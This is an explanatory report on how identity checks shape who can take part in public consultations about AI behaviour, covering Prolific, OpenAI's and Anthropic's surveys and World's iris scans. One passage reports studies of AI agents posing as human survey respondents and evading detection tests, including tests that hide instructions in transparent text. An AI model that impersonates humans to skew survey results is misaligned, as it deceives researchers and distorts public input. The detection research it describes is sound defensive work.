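# Who is left out when AI value input requires verified identity

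## What AI value input is and what an identity check does

AI value input is any process that collects people's views on how AI systems should behave so that developers or governments can act on them. The views may concern whether a chatbot should take sides on a disputed question, when it should give medical advice, or what an AI agent (a system that plans and acts for its user) may do without asking first. Some of these processes, whether in use or only proposed, admit only people who can prove who they are or that they have not taken part before. These checks keep out fake participants but also exclude some real people, and who is excluded depends a good deal on how the check works.

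### The main forms of input

In a preference survey, people judge examples. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports one by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries each looked at between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to every prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes to the rules, deferred others and rejected the rest.

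Deliberation takes longer because participants read briefing material, question experts and talk in small groups before they give an opinion. *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a forum held in November 2025 in collaboration with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, at which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents. Participants were wary of agents in medicine and finance, but grew more open to them if the user had to approve an action before it became final. The non-profit Collective Intelligence Project works on a larger scale. Its review *Democracy and AI* reports six dialogues in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries.

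A third approach lets the public write the principles. Constitutional AI trains a language model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had written its own list. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public for another. They recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, with quotas for age, gender, income and geography. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements.

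To choose among those statements, the researchers used an algorithm that sorted voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. Each statement's score was the estimated chance of agreement in one group multiplied by the chance in the other, so a statement that only one group supported scored low. They kept the best-scoring statements, down to a cut-off of 0.723, which gave them 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. However, nobody directly measured whether either model followed its principles, and the sample was small and entirely American.

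How much value input changes AI systems is open to dispute. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, concludes that the big developers have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them. OpenAI's revisions to its Model Spec are a modest exception. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes collective control of AI in terms of who participates at which stage, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input turns into influence. Identity checks affect who participates, before anyone has expressed a view.

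### Why organisers check identity

In a Sybil attack, one person opens many online accounts and poses as many participants to gain extra influence. Organisers who recruit through a survey panel, as the Collective Intelligence Project does through the company Prolific for its *Global Dialogues*, rely on whatever defences the panel company has, while those who open a website to anyone have to build their own.

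OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to build a prototype, engage at least 500 participants and publish its findings by October of that year. OpenAI's criteria included robustness, meaning measures against trolling and fake accounts, and inclusiveness, meaning strategies for bringing in people from diverse backgrounds and with different levels of familiarity with AI. OpenAI also preferred processes that run virtually and at scale. These aims conflict because an organiser who never meets the participants needs some remote sign that they are real, and some real people will be unable to give one. The programme funded ten teams across 12 countries, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), though OpenAI had said from the start that the results would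 not bind its decisions.

Some defences don't require checking identity. Huang and colleagues made participants vote on 30 statements before they could add one of their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Such a rule makes each fake identity more work to use, but it doesn't stop a patient attacker from voting under two names.

### Four things a check can establish

An identity check can show any of four separate things about a participant: that they are human and not a program; that they are unique, meaning they have not already enrolled; that they are eligible, for example because they are an adult or live in the country holding the consultation; or that they are a particular named person.

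To count opinions fairly, an organiser needs to know that each participant is human and is counted only once, and sometimes that they are eligible, but the count doesn't require their names. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the US federal standard for identity proofing, gives examples of situations that call for a reliable link to a real-life person: sensitive government services, regulated financial transactions, and high-risk actions such as changing the flow of water from a dam. It also provides for services with no identity proofing. A survey about how polite a chatbot should be seems closer to those services than to the earlier examples, though a consultation that bound a government might not be.

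In practice an organiser seldom buys one of the four findings by itself, because each of the common methods yields a bundle.

In a document-and-selfie check, the participant photographs a passport or identity card and then their own face. Software or a person examines the document for signs of forgery and may compare its details with the issuer's records. Face-matching software compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. A liveness check, such as asking the participant to turn their head or blink, guards against someone holding up a picture. The face comparison is one-to-one, so by itself it cannot detect that the same person has already enrolled with a different document.

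A **biometric uniqueness check** compares a new face, fingerprint or iris with those of everyone already enrolled. If the system finds no match, the person counts as new. If it finds one, a trained operator decides whether it is a real duplicate or a mistake, as the World Bank's *Proofing identity claims* explains. The check doesn't need a name, so someone who enrols under a false name can still enrol only once. World, a project that scans irises, is the best-known attempt to use this method for proof of personhood, meaning evidence that an account belongs to one real, unique human.

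In a **phone check**, the organiser sends a code to a phone number and the participant types it in. This proves little more than that the participant controls the number at that moment, because one person can hold several numbers and a family can share one.

**Vouching** means that someone the organiser already trusts attests to the participant's identity, or to part of it, such as where they live. In India's national ID system, as the World Bank describes it, approved "introducers" such as teachers and postal workers vouch for people without papers. A central registry records whom each introducer has vouched for, and false statements carry penalties. The system works only if people who need an introducer can reach one.

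| Check | Human | Unique | Eligible | Named individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document and selfie | Yes, if the liveness check holds | Only with a further search for duplicates | Yes, for facts on the document | Yes |
| Biometric uniqueness check | Yes, if the capture is live | Yes, within that one register | No | No |
| Phone check | Weakly | Weakly | Barely (a country code) | Not without the phone company's records |
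| Vouching | Yes, if the voucher is honest | Only with a record of who has enrolled | Yes, for what the voucher knows | Yes, if the voucher knows the name |

Personhood credentials, which show that their holder is a real person and disclose nothing else, are an attempt to unpick the bundle.

Biometric methods also make mistakes about honest people, and the mistakes differ between one-to-one and one-to-many comparison. A one-to-one check can fail to accept a genuine person, which is called a false rejection. The World Bank's *About This Primer* gives the example of a finger placed so that the sensor catches only part of the print. A one-to-many uniqueness check can produce a false match, which makes a newcomer look like someone already enrolled, and this becomes more likely as the register grows. If any single comparison wrongly matches two different people with probability *p*, and comparisons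 are independent, a newcomer to a register of *N* people has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* chance of at least one false match. With invented figures of one in 100 million for *p* and one million for *N*, the chance is about 1%. This is why a trained operator decides what happens to people who are flagged as matches.

### The gates

A genuine, eligible person can be left out at any of four successive points. They must hold a document the organiser accepts, reach the device or office where the check takes place, and pass the match. They must also be willing to go through with the check, and someone who fears the police or dislikes face scans may not be.

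The losses multiply. The following figures are invented, and each rate applies only to those who passed the gate before. In a well-placed group, 90% hold an accepted document, 95% of those can reach the check, 97% of those pass the match and 85% of those are willing:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.85 ≈ 0.705

The process admits about 705 people in every 1,000. In a badly placed group the rates are 10%, 80%, 95% and 60%:

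0.10 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 0.046

The identity check admits about 46 in every 1,000 people in the second group. People in the well-placed group are some fifteen times as likely to get in, and most of that gap comes from the document gate, where the pass rates differ by a factor of nine. The face match hardly matters, with pass rates of 97% and 95%, and perfect face recognition would raise the second group's total only from 46 to 48. An exception route (an alternative way in for people who cannot pass the standard check) that raised the group's pass rate at the document gate from 10% to 50% would bring the total to about 228, if the people it let through then passed the later gates as often as people with documents do. They might not, because people without documents are probably also less likely to own a smartphone. For the same reason, an organiser cannot multiply four national averages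 to estimate the total.

### People without papers

Three groups in these debates are easily confused. Citizens without papers have a nationality but cannot prove it, often because nobody registered their birth. Undocumented migrants live in a country without legal permission but may hold a valid passport from another. A stateless person is someone whom no state considers a national under its law.

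Stateless people, people without documents and irregular migrants are overlapping groups. Manby (2025), in *Statelessness and digital identity*, points out that some stateless people hold documents, but none that recognise a nationality, and that many people without documents could confirm a nationality with help. Most stateless people live in the country where they were born, though officials there may treat them as irregular migrants. Very few states have a procedure for determining who is stateless, so it is often unknown whether a particular person without papers is stateless.

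A migrant with a foreign passport can pass a document-and-selfie check if the organiser accepts foreign passports, but is more likely to drop out at the last step, out of fear. A citizen without papers fails at the first step, though a birth certificate would fix that. A stateless person may have no such fix, and depends on whether the organiser accepts a refugee card or a residence permit.

The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people, about one in ten worldwide, lack official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. Over half are children whose births nobody registered. Most consultations on AI are for adults, so the total overstates how many potential participants lack a document. In most regions nearly every adult has an ID, but in Sub-Saharan Africa about 80% do, and in nine of its countries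 fewer than 70% do.

How many people an identity check excludes depends largely on what the organiser accepts. If the organiser accepts only a digital ID that works online, the number of people without one rises to 2.9 billion, by the World Bank's count. A phone check would still exclude many adults without an ID, because about 41% of them say they cannot buy a SIM card.

Far fewer people are recorded as stateless. *Global Trends* (2026), from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), estimates that there were 4.5 million at the end of 2025, including 1.8 million Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar. The estimate uses data from 100 countries, and some states with known stateless populations report no data, so UNHCR thinks the true number is likely to be much higher. The estimate also includes people of undetermined nationality, some of whom may turn out to have citizenship. Part of the recent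 rise in Bangladesh came from better biometric enrolment of stateless people who had arrived in earlier years but had not been counted.

### Two errors to weigh

An organiser who adds a check exchanges one kind of error for another. The error from leaving people out is coverage bias, which arises because some people could never have been asked. Its size is

excluded share × (average among the included − average among the excluded).

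Suppose a check excludes 10% of the public, and 60% of the included but only 30% of the excluded favour some rule for chatbots. True support is 57%, but the consultation reports 60%, so the 30-point gap between the two groups has shifted the result by 3 points. A larger sample does not reduce this error, because it still leaves out the excluded group.

Fake answers shift the result in a similar way, by

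fake share × (average among the fakes − average among genuine participants).

If genuine support is 60% and 5% of the entries are fake, all of them in favour, the reported figure becomes 62%. The attacker would need 7.5% of the entries to distort the result as much as the coverage bias above.

By this arithmetic, a check is worth having when it removes more error from fakes than it adds through exclusion. The formulas for the two errors are similar, but an attacker chooses how extreme the fake answers are and can keep adding them while they are cheap to produce. The views of excluded people have a definite average, which the organiser doesn't know and can't find out with the check in place. Without evidence about both errors, the organiser can only guess whether the check removes more error than it adds.

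Other filters also bias coverage, and identity checks add to their effect. OpenAI acknowledges that its 2025 survey introduced selection bias by requiring participants to read English. Huang and colleagues screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, reasoning that this would not bias the sample too much because 58% of Americans had already heard of or used ChatGPT. But if the filter removed anything like the other 42%, even a 10-point gap between the people kept and the people removed would move a result by about 4 points.

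Averages can also make exclusion look less harmful than it is. Leaving out 1% of the public whose agreement rate differs from everyone else's by 30 percentage points shifts the overall result by 0.3 points. No one would notice that shift, even if the 1% were an entire minority with the most to lose from a particular rule. A consensus score like the one in *Collective Constitutional AI* is more sensitive. A statement with 90% agreement in each of two opinion groups scores 0.81, which clears the cut-off of 0.723. If a third group has only 30% agreement, the score falls to 0.24. The third group can therefore block the statement, but only if enough of its members take part for the algorithm to identify them as a group.

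Pollsters usually correct a lopsided sample by weighting, which means counting the answers of an under-represented group more heavily. If the badly placed group in the example of the invented gates is a tenth of the population, it will make up about 0.7% of those admitted. In a sample of 1,000 that is seven people, and each of their answers needs a weight of about 14 to bring the group to its true share. Seven people are too few to represent a tenth of the public reliably, and these seven are unusual members of their group, since they have the documents, the phone and the willingness that most of the others lack. If nobody from a group responds, there are no answers to weight. The organiser can then only give extra weight to people who resemble the missing ones in age, income or region, and assume that having no papers makes no difference to what a person thinks.

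## Identity checks in AI surveys and AI user accounts

Prolific pays people to take part in online research and supplies participants for the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. Its panel members must verify their identity by showing a government document and their face before they can open any study, so researchers who use Prolific to ask the public about AI hear only from people who have done this. AI companies also question their own users, who need an account to take part. Since April 2026, Anthropic has required a document, and in some cases a selfie, from a small number of people with Claude accounts.

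### How Prolific checks a participant

Applicants to Prolific must be adults, and they join a waiting list. According to Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*, a description of its safeguards that researchers can cite, the people it invites must take a document-and-selfie check and confirm a phone number and an email address. Prolific examines their internet address, which gives a rough location, and looks for people who have opened several accounts. It also screens newcomers for signs of AI misuse, rushing and careless answers.

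The document step uses software from Onfido, which the identity firm Entrust owns. According to Prolific's *Verifying your identity FAQ*, applicants photograph the physical document, since Prolific refuses photocopies and screenshots. They then film themselves looking at the camera and slowly turning their head from left to right, without any glasses or hat that might get in the way. Some disabled people cannot do this. Anyone without a working camera may borrow a phone from a friend or relative.

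Onfido gives Prolific the applicant's name, date of birth and the country that issued the document. Researchers normally get none of this, because Prolific identifies participants to them only by a code. The organiser of an AI survey can therefore count each real person once, as fairness requires, without learning who they are. Participants still have to identify themselves to both Onfido and Prolific.

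The checks continue after enrolment. Prolific asks for new selfie videos at unannounced intervals and removes people whose answers researchers reject too often. Someone who fails the first identity check gets no account, and if Prolific closes an account over a failed check, the owner is not allowed to open another. Support staff handle appeals and unusual cases, but the FAQ lists no other way to join for a person who has no accepted document.

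### Which countries and documents count

Prolific ordinarily accepts people living in 40 countries and territories. Most are members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, but Prolific excludes four members: Turkey, Lithuania, Colombia and Costa Rica. It accepts no African or South Asian countries, and the only Latin American ones it accepts are Brazil, Chile and Mexico. Someone in Lagos or Delhi with a valid passport and a good phone can join the waiting list but cannot ordinarily join the panel.

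Prolific sometimes invites people from outside its usual countries, and then prefers to see a passport. The Collective Intelligence Project's dialogues reached more than 70 countries in 2025, so participants in at least 30 of them must have joined by special invitation or through another recruiter.

In supported countries, Prolific normally requires an identity document from the country where the applicant lives. It also accepts residence permit cards and visa pages with a photograph, and EU citizens living in another EU country can use an ID from their home country. UK residents whose document comes from outside the UK and Ireland must also generate a "share code" on a government website, which lets Prolific confirm their immigration status.

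For many migrants, these rules make the identity check a test of lawful residence as well. An undocumented migrant in London may hold a genuine passport that matches their face and still have no immigration status to confirm. A stateless person can pass with a residence permit card, but probably not without one.

Some citizens who have identity documents may also have trouble. Prolific lists driving licences from the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Australia, and identity cards from the EU and US states. A Brazilian with a national identity card but no passport has no document on the list, though Prolific may be more flexible in practice.

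Prolific's country list probably excludes far more people than its document rules do. The panel does not ordinarily recruit anywhere in sub-Saharan Africa, where the World Bank finds that about one adult in five has no ID. Dropping the document check but keeping the country list would not help adults there.

### What the admission figures show

Prolific says that it invites 13% of waiting-list applicants and that 55% of those pass onboarding:

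0.13 × 0.55 ≈ 0.07

About seven in every 100 applicants end up on the panel. Of the other 93, 87 never reached an identity check. Prolific tells waitlisted people from unsupported countries that it may contact them if an opening suits their profile, and it presumably rations places for everyone else in much the same way.

The second figure is harder to interpret because it combines identity failures with Prolific's screening for careless or AI-written answers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of the people invited failed the identity check and 42% of the rest failed the quality screening. About 55% would pass both, and that rate would be the same if the two percentages were swapped. The published total therefore fits either a trivial identity problem or a serious one.

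Prolific publishes an error rate for the identity check, but only for impostors. According to the pack, fewer than 0.1% of fraudulent documents or identities get past the software. The pack gives no rate for false rejections and no breakdown of who drops out. An organiser can cite it to show reviewers that few fakes got in, but can't use it to calculate coverage bias, which depends on the share of genuine people kept out and how their views differ.

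The device a survey panel is designed for can also narrow who takes part, independently of identity checks. Prolific cites a 2025 comparison by Esch, Mylonopoulos and Theoharakis, who found that panels built around mobile phones reach different groups, although those people score lower on attention and comprehension. In its summary, Prolific acknowledges that panels designed mainly for desktop computers, including its own, may be less representative as a result.

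### AI agents as survey-takers

Panel companies have a good reason to check identities. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in *PNAS* in 2025 that AI agents can complete online surveys with coherent answers and escape nearly every existing detection method (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026). *AI bots ‘can pass as humans in online political surveys’* (Blakely, 2025) reported that scientists had called for pollsters to be required to prove that their participants are real people.

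Westwood showed that such agents could work, but not how many were actually taking surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 tests for AI to 211 people in person to learn how often real humans fail them. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of the humans failed them. The researchers kept five that fewer than 2% of humans failed and that caught more than 40% of ordinary commercial agents. One of the five measured typing rhythm, and two hid an instruction in transparent text, which an AI agent reads but a person doesn't see.

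They then surveyed between 76 and 205 people on each of seven platforms and flagged anyone who failed at least one of the five tests.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

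The difference between Prolific's rate and the in-person group's was not statistically significant. MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, did far worse than the rest. A failed test doesn't prove that an AI answered, because people at home can paste text or look things up in ways that people sitting with a research assistant cannot.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the platforms with low rates enrol people in ways that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. This is only weak support for identity checks, because the platforms also differ in how they monitor and recruit people, and nobody has tested what happens when a single panel removes its identity check.

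In the same survey, fake answers distorted the results of a question about AI. The researchers asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people surveyed in person. After the researchers dropped the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. Anyone using the raw MTurk data would have concluded that the public was much more accepting of the practice.

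A determined attacker could probably do better than the agents now on these platforms. For one trial, an expert who knew all five tests built an agent to beat them, and the final version escaped detection every time. The designer did not try to beat one of the tests, because doing so would have broken browser rules. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to make money.

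Someone who wanted to change the rules for a chatbot might see the cost differently. At $6.23 each, 81 fake responses cost about $500. Added to 1,000 genuine ones, they would make up 7.5% of the total, enough to raise support from 60% to 63%. On a panel that checks identity, the attacker also needs 81 accounts, each with an identity document and a live face that matches it. These are much harder to buy, which is the best argument for the check.

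### Disputes over the threat

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) think Westwood overstated the danger. In *Reply to Westwood*, they distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when a person hands them a link, and agents that operate inside a panel without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent on a panel like Prolific would also need a credible account history and would have to avoid looking like part of a coordinated group. *PNAS* rejected the reply. One of its five writers works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, but their distinction seems right.

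Prolific also paid for its own study. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably didn't write, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Westwood, who had declined to collaborate, pointed to Prolific's financial stake and its refusal to let outsiders test the detection tool. The percentages are well below those of Zhang and colleagues, who used different tests, but both teams found that MTurk was by far the worst.

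Leib Litman, a co-founder of the panel company CloudResearch, blames most bad data on people rather than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes his team's work on MTurk accounts with a history of poor answers. The team showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, and 96% of them gave the Indian name. Video interviews confirmed that suspicious respondents were real people, often with little English, who were trying to earn money from surveys meant for people in other countries. On Facebook, people were buying and selling MTurk identities.

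A document check is well suited to stopping this kind of fraud, because the impostor is human and may have only one account. But the country rules partly cause the fraud. A survey of Americans has good reason to exclude someone in India, but a consultation meant to represent the world does not. If such a consultation recruits from an ordinary panel, it will exclude the honest people in India along with the impostors.

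An identity document also doesn't show who wrote the answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study with Prolific participants, all of whom had passed the identity check. On a page with an open-ended question, 45% tried to copy or paste, though some may have had innocent reasons. Prolific says its internal audits put AI-assisted answering below 1%, and it offers researchers an optional tool that catches about four in five such answers. The gap between 45% and 1% can't be explained without knowing what the people who tried to copy or paste were doing.

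### OpenAI's participants

OpenAI has not said which platform it used to recruit participants for its 2025 survey, so readers cannot tell whether they went through an identity check. It does say that about a third lived in the United States, and that participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. It attributes the selection bias to the English requirement and to "other criteria" that it does not list.

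Agreement with the Model Spec averaged 80% but varied considerably by subject. It was high on honesty, humility and fairness, while disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People who don't read English might well have different views on those subjects from people who do, so the survey is probably least reliable where OpenAI most needed guidance.

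In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the same participants' work into a public dataset. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt from −10 to 10, and could write their own. In the full version of the dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by one person therefore still carries half the weight of one with the same average rating from 16 people, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. Excluding people removes ideas as well as ratings, because nobody can rate the criteria that excluded people would have written.

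A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and it is less inclusive. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes a criterion that the answer should give Islamic context, but the short list of four does not. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views in their participant pool, and that recruitment channels, eligibility rules and people's own decisions to take part shaped that pool.

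They also tested how far the criteria applied beyond the people who wrote them. They scored new answers using the criteria and asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones, from 31 countries, to rank them. In both groups, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. This is mildly reassuring about people OpenAI can recruit, but provides little evidence about anyone else.

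OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a summary of the ten projects the company funded, contains evidence that online recruitment affects the answers. Some teams reported that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of how AI models behave. Most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide because the platforms they consulted didn't reach them.

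A ranking task like the one in the 2025 survey may partly avoid this bias. A participant who likes all four answers must still put them in order, so general enthusiasm doesn't affect the ranking, but it can affect the results of a survey that asks whether people approve of an AI system's behaviour.

Even when people can take part, organisers may not be able to use what they say. The team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, held discussions online and in person, but speech-recognition software struggled to transcribe Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon.

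### Claude users and their accounts

During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by a version of Claude. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people took part, in 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviewer asked what they hoped for and feared from AI, and Anthropic says the answers inform how it builds Claude.

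Anyone with an account could take part, which made this survey far more open than Prolific's 40-country panel. Respondents were still unevenly spread, with about 23,000 in North America and about 2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa, which has a much larger population. This imbalance affects the totals because 18% of respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic also warns that respondents were active users who already found AI valuable enough to keep using it.

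Anthropic introduced identity checks through a company called Persona in April 2026, too late to affect the December interviews. A spokesperson said the checks applied to "a small number of cases" where activity looked fraudulent or abusive, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. In June, another spokesperson described them as a way to appeal for a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

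Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* currently requires users to have a physical, undamaged, unexpired government photo ID, and a phone with a camera in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not photocopies, digital IDs such as mobile driving licences, or temporary paper IDs. Someone replacing a licence may therefore have to wait for the plastic card. As worded, the government-ID rule would also exclude refugee cards from the UN refugee agency, which is not a government.

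These rules are looser than Prolific's in one important respect. Anthropic doesn't say that the document must come from the country where the user lives, so in principle a migrant can use a foreign passport. Users who fail can try several times, switch to another document and then ask Anthropic to review the case.

Passing the check may not be enough to keep the account. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) relays complaints, first collected by the news site Meduza, from Russian passport holders who lost their accounts after verifying. One was a paying subscriber on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Others were in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's published guidance doesn't list Russian citizenship as a reason for suspension, and the company has not addressed the specific complaints.

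Nobody has shown that nationality caused the suspensions. If Anthropic mostly asks for ID when it has already flagged an account, many of the people it asks will lose their accounts whatever passport they hold. Finding out whether Russians fare worse would require comparing them with other flagged users, and only Anthropic has those figures. If they do fare worse, people would be excluded because their ID shows where they come from, even though it proved what the check required.

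The checks affect so few accounts that they would barely change the totals in any future round of interviews, even if almost no one of a particular nationality took part.

For now, identity verification and consultation remain separate. The privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 added descriptions of the data Anthropic collects in identity checks and when people join its studies. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists these as unrelated changes and does not make identity checks a condition of joining a study. Some users may leave over identity checks before the checks could affect whether they are consulted. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* describes objections to the collection of ID images and facial geometry, and to Persona's investors.

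### How much it matters who answers

Anthropic (2026) also commissioned Anthropic Public Record, a survey of the wider public. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. The survey included people who don't use AI, so its results show what a consultation of users alone would miss.

Overall, 64% of respondents worried that people would lose their jobs to AI. The figure was 54% among people who used AI at work every day and 70% among people who didn't use AI at all. A survey of only daily work users would therefore have understated the public's worry by ten points. Daily work users were also less worried about becoming unable to think without AI, at 46% compared with 62% of people who never used AI at work.

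YouGov found that about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in private life. Of this group, 74% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, close to the 71% of the public who did. But these heavy users trusted AI companies more than other people did and were much less inclined to want development slowed or stopped. A close match on one question therefore doesn't mean that leaving a group out will have little effect on the others.

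These figures compare users with non-users, not people with and without ID, so the 16-point gap is not an estimate of the effect of an identity check. Non-users and people without ID may overlap somewhat, since people without ID can find it hard to get a phone contract or an account. But people without ID might worry more about an automated system refusing them a benefit than about losing an office job to AI, and we can't tell from the survey whether they do.

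YouGov's respondents were also all online. Anthropic weighted their answers to match the whole resident population aged 16 and over, which assumes that people who are never online think like internet users of the same age, education and background. The national margin of error is only 0.6 points, but it covers just the chance variation among people YouGov could reach, not any difference between them and everyone else.

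## World's iris scans and the regulators who suspended them

Prolific and Anthropic both start from a government document, but World, formerly Worldcoin, tries to do without one. It scans people's irises and gives each person a single credential, called a World ID, as proof of personhood. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the project in 2019, and the company Tools for Humanity develops it. WorldDAO's *Proof of Personhood (PoP)*, a chapter of the project's white paper, lists "the democratic governance of AI" among the high-stakes uses that need a secure and inclusive way to stop people registering twice.

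No AI consultation appears to have used World ID. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), the partners World announced in April 2026 include Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder and Shopify, none of which is in the business of consulting the public. OpenAI hasn't said that it used World ID for its surveys, although Altman is involved in both companies. But World has put millions of people through a biometric uniqueness check, and regulators in several countries have ordered it to stop. Its record gives some idea of what could happen to a consultation that relied on such a check.

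### From an eye to a credential

To enrol, a user installs World's app on a smartphone. The app generates a private key, a secret number that stays on the phone, and a matching public key. The user then visits an Orb, a silver sphere about the size of a basketball, and shows it a QR code from the app. According to the Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025), which investigated the system and inspected two of the companies behind it, the Orb checks that a real person is standing in front of it and isn't wearing a contact lens with a false iris pattern. It then photographs the eyes, and its software turns the pictures into an iris code, a string of zeros and ones. The software discards some detail so that the code stays much the same when the camera angle changes.

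World compares the new code with every stored code by counting the positions at which the two differ, a measure called the Hamming distance. The codes 10110 and 10011, for example, differ in two positions out of five. Two scans of the same eye never match perfectly, so World sets a threshold. If the new code differs from a stored one in fewer positions than the threshold, World treats the person as already enrolled and turns them away. Otherwise it keeps the code for future comparisons and adds the public key to a list on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger.

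When a service later asks for proof of personhood, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the other side that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Here the statement is that the phone holds a private key matching some public key on the list. As WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* explains, the phone also calculates a number called a nullifier:

nullifier = hash(private key, context)

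A hash is a function that scrambles its inputs in a way nobody can feasibly reverse. The context is a label for one service or one vote. A person always produces the same nullifier in the same context, so a service can refuse a nullifier it has already seen. The person's nullifier changes from one context to another, so two services that compared records couldn't tell they had dealt with the same person.

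An organiser could use a consultation as the context and attach each participant's answers to the proof. The organiser would then know that each set of answers came from a different enrolled person, but not that person's identity, country, age or language. Quotas and weighting would have to rely on what participants chose to say about themselves.

The anonymity isn't complete. The Bavarian authority found that World receives the user's IP address every time someone uses a World ID.

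World has also changed how it stores the codes. Until May 2024 it kept them as plain text in one database. It then began splitting each code into two pieces and giving each piece to a different company. In a simplified version, World might split a stored digit 1 into 38 and −37. A company holding only one of these numbers couldn't work out the digit, which is their sum.

The two companies can compare a new code with the stored one without putting the stored code back together. If *x* is a stored digit and *y* is the new one, *y* + (1 − 2*y*)*x* equals 0 when they match and 1 when they don't. Each company can multiply its own piece of *x* by (1 − 2*y*), and the two results plus *y* add up to the same value. If the pieces are 38 and −37 and *y* is 0, the total is 38 − 37 + 0 = 1, a mismatch. Adding up the totals for all the digits gives the Hamming distance.

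But somebody could still put the pieces of iris data back together. In the first version, the two companies holding them were Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary and a subsidiary of the Worldcoin Foundation, which was in charge of the data at the time. Both used Amazon's cloud. The Bavarian authority thought this gave very limited protection. World later gave pieces to more independent bodies, including the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, according to DL News' *Sam Altman's World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*.

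### Where the users are

By World's own count, about 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, which is about 0.2% of the world's population. It had a little over 4 million sign-ups when Spain first banned it in March 2024, according to Forkast's *Spain hits pause on Worldcoin’s data collection over privacy concerns*.

User figures by country are incomplete. Axios cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that roughly 1.1 million users, about 6% of the total, were in North America. Colombia had nearly two million in September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. Thailand had 1.2 million when its authorities intervened that November. Together, those two countries' counts equal about 18% of the April 2026 total, and regulators in both have ordered World to delete the data it collected there.

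A consultation that recruited through World ID would therefore skew very differently from one that used Prolific, which ordinarily accepts nobody from Colombia or Thailand. That difference might have made World ID attractive for a global consultation before regulators intervened.

### The argument for scanning irises

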